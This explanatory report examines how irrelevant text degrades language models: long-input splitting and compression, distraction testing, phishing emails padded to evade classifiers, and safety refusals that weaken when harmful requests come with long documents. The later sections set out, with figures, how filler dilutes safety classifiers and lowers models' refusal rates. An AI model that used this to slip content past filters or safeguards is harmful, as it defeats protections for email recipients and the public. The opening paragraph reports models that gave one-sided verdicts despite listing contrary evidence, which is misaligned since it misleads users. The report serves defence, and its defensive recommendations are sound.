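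A model may restate the right evidence and still not use it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models judged claims with mixed evidence, listing the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. So an office that asks a model to list lease dates before answering should read the list as well as the answer.

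### Splitting the input

A long input can also go to the model in parts, with a final step that merges the partial answers. Each part then has fewer passages competing for attention. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, treat the share of the ideal score that such a system keeps as a product:

$$\rho = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{merge}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

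The first factor falls when the answer depends on links between parts, the second when the final step merges good partial answers badly, and the third when the model makes mistakes within a part. If each factor is 0.9, the system gets 73% of the ideal score. Splitting the input works better when a single model reading all of it would lose more than the split system does. For very long inputs, the single model often did lose more, and a weaker model working in parts could beat GPT-4o reading the whole text at once.

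Xu and colleagues illustrate the merging problem with finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one part contains 1, 2 and 9, and another contains 5, 7 and 8. If each part returns its second-smallest number, the final step gets 2 and 7, which isn't enough to identify 2 as the answer. If each part returns its two smallest numbers, the final step gets 1, 2, 5 and 7, and the second-smallest of these is the answer. A person or model has to work out in advance what each part should return.

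Splitting is particularly weak against hard distractors. If the signed lease is in one part and the abandoned draft in another, the model reading the second part has no evidence against the draft and will report its date. The final step then receives two dates with little information about which is correct. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes earlier work that identifies such conflicts between parts as one of the two main problems of splitting, the other being parts that depend on each other. A partial remedy would be to have the model report, with each date, where it came from and whether the document was signed.

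Splitting a long document into parts doesn't always help, even when a model reads long documents badly. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 received documents of at least 100 pages as images and answered 817 questions about them. It scored 0.193 when the pages came in parts and 0.204 when they came all at once, compared with 0.444 on shorter documents. Many of the questions needed information from more than one part. The paper recommends searching for a few relevant pages instead.

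A more flexible approach lets the model decide how to split the input. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model writes small programs that examine a long text and can call a model again on chosen pieces. The extra calls helped most on tasks where almost every line mattered, and the method's cost was comparable to that of others. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced this work, found that letting the called models make further calls often led to failures. DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than 12 minutes on one question, checking answers it already had, and then didn't give its answer in the required format. In other cases the called models made up facts instead of searching the text.

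### Compressing the context

Compression replaces a long context with a shorter version, such as a summary or a selection of sentences. It can remove distractors and reduce the computation needed for every later step that uses the text, but it can also remove relevant evidence.

Man, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KEEP-Bench*, checked the compressed text itself for every fact a question required. They chose cases that are hard to compress, such as facts that held only under a stated condition, questions with two possible readings, and viewpoints that appeared in a single sentence. The best model they tested, Gemma 4 31B, kept all the required evidence in 66.8% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 61.6%. Programs built specially for compression stayed below 10%. The original texts averaged only about 3,000 tokens, so length can't be the main reason evidence was lost, but the models typically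 shortened them to a twentieth or less, which makes it hard to keep all the evidence. The test didn't include the most capable commercial models.

Keeping more evidence also required much more computation. Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters gave the best results per unit of computation, but each kept all the evidence less than 30% of the time. Compression saves much less computation if a large model has to do it.

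Lost evidence is easy to miss because the answer may stay the same. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a travel guide that loses the sentence "Drive on the right" when it is compressed. One model still answers "the right" because that is its default guess, so the compressed guide seems fine. A second model with a different default, given the same guide, answers "the left".

To detect such losses, Lei and Liu compare the scores a model gives to every possible next word before and after compression, including words it would almost never choose. They tested this on pairs of edits, in which one edit deleted a sentence containing evidence and the other deleted an equally long sentence without evidence. When the answer stayed the same after both edits, their method identified the harmful deletion 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also requires a model to read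 the full original, which cancels some of the saving from compression, and it works only if the user can see all the model's scores.

Some other failures are easier to spot. *LatentPress* (2026) reports that as compression increased, models more often returned blank or endlessly repeated text, or declined to answer questions they could answer from the full context. It also reports well-formed answers that were wrong. An office would have trouble noticing those without checking the source.

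### Measuring distraction before deployment

How much these remedies help depends on the model and the documents, so anyone deploying a model should test it on their own material. The basic test is to ask the same questions with and without noise, and a couple of hundred questions with known answers is a reasonable start.

The noise should resemble the text the model will be given in use. For an office with a document search, suitable hard distractors are the passages that rank highest for a question but don't answer it. Someone has to check that they don't, because a passage that contains the answer would hide the problem. It also helps to run a version with unrelated text of the same length and the needed passage in the same place. If accuracy drops equally with both kinds of text, length is the likely cause, and a better filter for hard distractors won't help much.

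Average accuracy can hide the effect of noise, which can correct some answers while spoiling others, so the tester should count the answers that flip in each direction. Answers also flip by chance. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, two identical runs will give one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Running the questions more than once without noise shows how many flips to expect by chance. The figures below are invented and assume a test with 200 questions.

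| Comparison | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | All flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs without noise | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 points |
| Without noise, then with noise | 24 | 8 | 32 | −8 points |

The noise seems to account for about 20 of the 32 flips, since 12 would be expected without it. If noise did no harm on balance, flips in both directions would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur less than once in a hundred tests. A single pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of how many flips happen by chance, so several runs of each version are better. With long inputs, this takes many tokens. Ten runs of 200 questions at 100,000 tokens each use 200 million. Running everything twice and then repeating only the questions that flipped, with and without noise, uses fewer tokens and shows which flips persist.

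Poor grading can create false flips. Gao and colleagues found that a program that looked for the exact reference answer wrongly failed 36 of 200 responses on one set of questions, for example because a model wrote "three" instead of "3". If noise only changes how a model phrases its answers, such a program will report distraction where there is none. The researchers used a model as the grader instead. When they checked a sample of 400 of its grades by hand, they found that it had wrongly failed 17 responses.

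The tester can then use the same questions to test a remedy, again with and without the noise, because a remedy that helps on cluttered inputs may do harm on clean ones. For compression, the tester should also check whether the shortened text still contains the needed evidence, even when the answer is right.

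## Phishing detection and refusals when the input is long

Many systems meant to stop phishing are language models or similar classifiers, so irrelevant text can distract them too. A filter may overlook the harmful part of a long message, and a model may fail to refuse a harmful request that comes with a long document. But irrelevant text can also make the models that phishers use work worse.

### A padded attachment

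In July 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which reports on current attacks, published *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment* (Kopriva, 2026). It describes a phishing email that posed as a Microsoft Teams notification and had a web page for stealing passwords attached. The attachment was about 2.6 megabytes, but roughly 97% of it was meaningless filler that the recipient would never see.

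Kopriva gives two possible explanations. The filler may have been meant to dilute a classifier's score, since a small harmful part may have little effect on the score for the whole file. Or the sender may have wanted to exceed the scanner's limit on time or size, so that the scanner would stop early or skip the file. Kopriva thinks the second is more likely, because the filler did nothing to disguise the harmful part and any bulk would have served the purpose. Kopriva calls all of this "informed speculation" and adds that any reasonably capable model would easily recognise such filler. The client's email filter caught the message, so the case doesn't show that the filler worked.

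Security companies have described similar emails. *Creating Noise* (Dyer, 2026) analyses 40 of them and gives much the same two reasons for the added text. Some filters weigh harmless signs against suspicious ones, and some release an email if scanning it takes too long. Dyer calls the technique emerging, but Egress (2024) had described it in nearly identical words about a year and a half earlier.

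Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text between April and July. Barracuda sells email security and counted the emails it had detected, so the figure doesn't measure how many got past other filters. The emails were bulk messages about gift cards and reward points, which someone could write without a long-context model or any facts about the recipients.

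### How much filler weakens detection

The best measurements concern safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 of them on short unsafe texts surrounded by harmless Wikipedia passages. The unsafe texts covered many kinds of harm and weren't specifically phishing. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the unsafe texts when the whole input was about 250 words long, but only 25% at about 32,000 words. The table shows the percentages for five of the classifiers.

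| Classifier | 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84 | 81 | 69 |
| PolyGuard | 92 | 87 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict setting) | 88 | 80 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| WildGuard | 86 | 14 | 0 |

The classifiers differ so much that a good result on short text is weak evidence of a good result on long text. WildGuard did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard at 250 words but caught almost nothing at 32,000.

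To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe text. Detection then fell only from 85% to 67.5% over the same range, so dilution caused most of the loss. In another test, six classifiers caught 47.8% of the unsafe texts in inputs of 8,000 words or more. When the researchers hid the filler from the classifiers' attention, this rose to 70.2%. When they instead hid the unsafe text and left an equally small amount of filler visible, the classifiers still answered "unsafe" 24% of the time. The classifiers may therefore have answered "unsafe" for some of the 47.8% without detecting the unsafe text.

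Filler on the same topic as the unsafe text hurt detection slightly less than random filler, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. The reverse is true in question answering, where similar text is the most distracting. This is probably because a similar passage can contain a competing answer to a question, but nothing that competes with the signs that a text is unsafe. The researchers suggest that similar filler may even keep the classifier sensitive to the topic.

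An earlier study looked at whether models can point out the harmful sentences in a long input. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences from social media and other online comments, and asked which ones were hateful, offensive or toxic. They varied four things:

- the length of the list, from 600 to 6,000 tokens (and up to 30,000 for two of the models)
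- the harmful share, from 5% to 50%
- the position of the harmful sentences
- whether the harm was explicit or implicit

Given one sentence at a time, the models caught between 73% and 98% of the harmful ones, depending on the model and the type of harm. They caught a smaller share in long lists, and the share fell further as the researchers added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. The models were best overall at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones when about a quarter of the text was harmful. They also tended to do better when the harmful sentences came near the beginning. In long lists, they often flagged about the right number of sentences but chose the wrong ones.

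Implicit harm was harder to detect even in single sentences. Qwen 2.5 caught 87% of the explicitly offensive sentences but only 59% of the implicitly offensive ones. This suggests that personalised phishing could be hard to detect, since it may contain nothing openly harmful. However, these were small models reading random sentences, and a larger model might do much better on a real email.

### Refusals with a long document

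*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still respond safely to a harmful request when it comes with a long document. Each of its 1,543 cases pairs a request with one or more real documents on a related topic, averaging 5,424 words. For example, a request for ways to deal drugs came with a study of drug dealers. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for four of the 16 models.

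| Model | Request alone | Request with document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 |

These models are all old, so their scores aren't a guide to current ones. The scoring also exaggerates how much adding a document reduces safety. The researchers ran each case with the request before the document and again with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe, whereas the request alone had to pass only once. If the document had no effect and GPT-4o's two responses were independent, both would be safe 54% of the time (0.737 × 0.737). The scoring could explain up to about 19 of the 33 points GPT-4o lost, but probably fewer, since a model tends to treat the same request the same way twice. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's drop would remain even after adjusting for the scoring.

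In a test with 400 of the cases, all four models gave the fewest safe responses when the document was relevant to the request. Irrelevant documents and random words reduced safety less, which suggests that much of the effect isn't due to distraction by irrelevant text. When the researchers varied the length, GPT-4o's safety rate fell sharply with the first 500 words of relevant text, then hardly changed as the text grew to several thousand words. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew.

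There is much less evidence on whether the position of the request matters. Lu and colleagues describe two cases, one with Claude 3.5 Haiku and one with Llama 3.1 70B, in which the model complied when the request came before the document and refused when it came after. They suggest that when the request came first, the thousands of words after it drew the model's attention away from it. These are only two selected cases, so we can't tell from them how often the order changes the response.

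A reminder to behave safely raised GPT-4o's safety rate with documents from 40.4% to 87.4%, and a stronger prompt that put safety ahead of other goals raised it to 95.2%. Every request in the test was meant to be harmful, so these results don't show how many harmless requests the prompts would block.

Training can also help. In a separate project also called *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on safe responses to long inputs, averaging about 41,000 tokens. This improved safety on long inputs more than training on a mixture of short safety examples and ordinary long documents. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to refuse short requests will reliably refuse long ones.

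Newer results suggest that the problem persists in a narrower form. The 2026 paper *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that reasoning models are more reliable when a harmful aim is explicit than when they have to infer it from a long input. This weakness often grows as the input gets longer. The study isn't about phishing, but its findings may apply because phishers have an obvious reason not to state their aim.

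### Noise in the attacker's model

Irrelevant text can also make a model less useful to someone with harmful aims. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave language model agents with simulated tools both harmful tasks, such as fraud, and similar harmless ones. They padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material.

Adding random tokens to the input raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate from about 5% to 40% and lowered Grok 4 Fast's from about 80%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. The paper gives Grok 4 Fast's final rate as about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that all the additional refusals came from safety training, so a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at recognising harm.

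The agents also got worse at the tasks themselves. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful ones fell by about two-thirds. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks. The models are from 2025 and the tasks came with detailed instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform when it has to make its own plan.

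The same weakness may help explain why the emails based on the longest profiles got the fewest clicks in Braunschweig.

Noise probably hurts detection more than it hurts the writing of an ordinary phishing email, because phishers have more control over it than defenders do. A phisher can cut the material for their own model down to a page of facts and still pad the message that a filter has to read. Noise could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker whose agent has to work through a stolen mailbox.

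The phisher's advantage is limited, though, because a padded email must still persuade its recipient, who has to see a short, convincing message without the filler. If a filter can isolate that message, it again has only a short text to judge. A phisher gains less from using noise to weaken a model's refusals, because the noise may stay in the context and interfere with the task the phisher wants done.

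A model that was better at selecting relevant text would help both defenders and phishers. A filter using it would be more likely to detect one harmful sentence in a long email, and a phisher using it would be more likely to find one useful fact in a long file. It may help defenders more, at least against ordinary phishing, because a phisher can already write a good email from a page of text.

### What defenders can do

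A filter can start by removing text that the recipient can't see. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* recommends doing this before any classifier reads the email, and Barracuda recommends comparing the visible message with its source. In one Cisco Talos example, a little hidden text made GPT-4o mini read a phishing email as an attempt to schedule a meeting instead of a request for action.

Hidden text is also a warning sign in itself. It was much more common in spam than in legitimate mail in about a month of emails that Cisco's customers had reclassified. Legitimate senders also hide parts of an email, for instance to fit different screen sizes, so hidden text doesn't prove that an email is phishing.

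If the remaining text is long, a filter can score its parts separately and raise an alarm if any part looks harmful. Chen, Wu and Hu tried this with six classifiers. At 32,000 words, the classifiers' F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 40 to 79. The method used almost three times as much computation at that length. Across all lengths, the false-positive rate rose from 17% to 29%.

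More false alarms are to be expected, because each part is another chance for a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless part with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N parts is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If f is 1%, a message split into 64 parts would set off a false alarm 47% of the time. In the experiment, harmless texts of 32,000 words set off false alarms 35% of the time when split into 64 parts and 75% when split into 512. The rate might be higher for real mail, because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia passage that one of their screening classifiers flagged. An office would therefore want to split only long messages and keep the parts large.

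Splitting can also hide what makes a message suspicious. A request to change bank details may look suspicious only next to the claim that the sender has lost their phone. Ghorbanpour and Fraser make a similar point about checking sentences one by one, which they also consider expensive. A filter can avoid part of this problem by scoring the whole message too. *LongGuard* does this and keeps any alarm that the classifier raises on the full text.

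Another option is to change how a detector combines its scores. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) replaces a plain average with one that gives suspicious tokens more weight:

$$s = \sum_t w_t s_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

Here s_t is the harm score of token t, w_t is its weight, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose one token scores 8 and 99 others score 0. The plain average is 0.08. With τ = 1, the high-scoring token gets 97% of the weight and the weighted average is about 7.7. In the paper's test on harmful requests, the weighted average stayed far above the alarm threshold even with 256 harmless sentences added, and the false-positive rate didn't rise. Adjusting the threshold for the plain average also worked in that test, because the harmless sentences lowered the average by only a limited amount.

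Finally, a filter that runs out of time before it finishes scanning an email should hold the email or send it to a slower check instead of delivering it. That would remove the benefit that Kopriva thinks the sender of the padded attachment wanted. The same rule should apply when a classifier gives no usable verdict, which happened with 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's at 32,000 words.

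Holding emails that exceed the limit will delay some genuine ones with large attachments. If one in 200 emails exceeded the limit, an office that receives 10,000 a day would have to hold 50. A slower check that first removed filler could probably clear many of them quickly. Removing the filler would shrink the attachment that Kopriva described from 2.6 megabytes to about 11 kilobytes.
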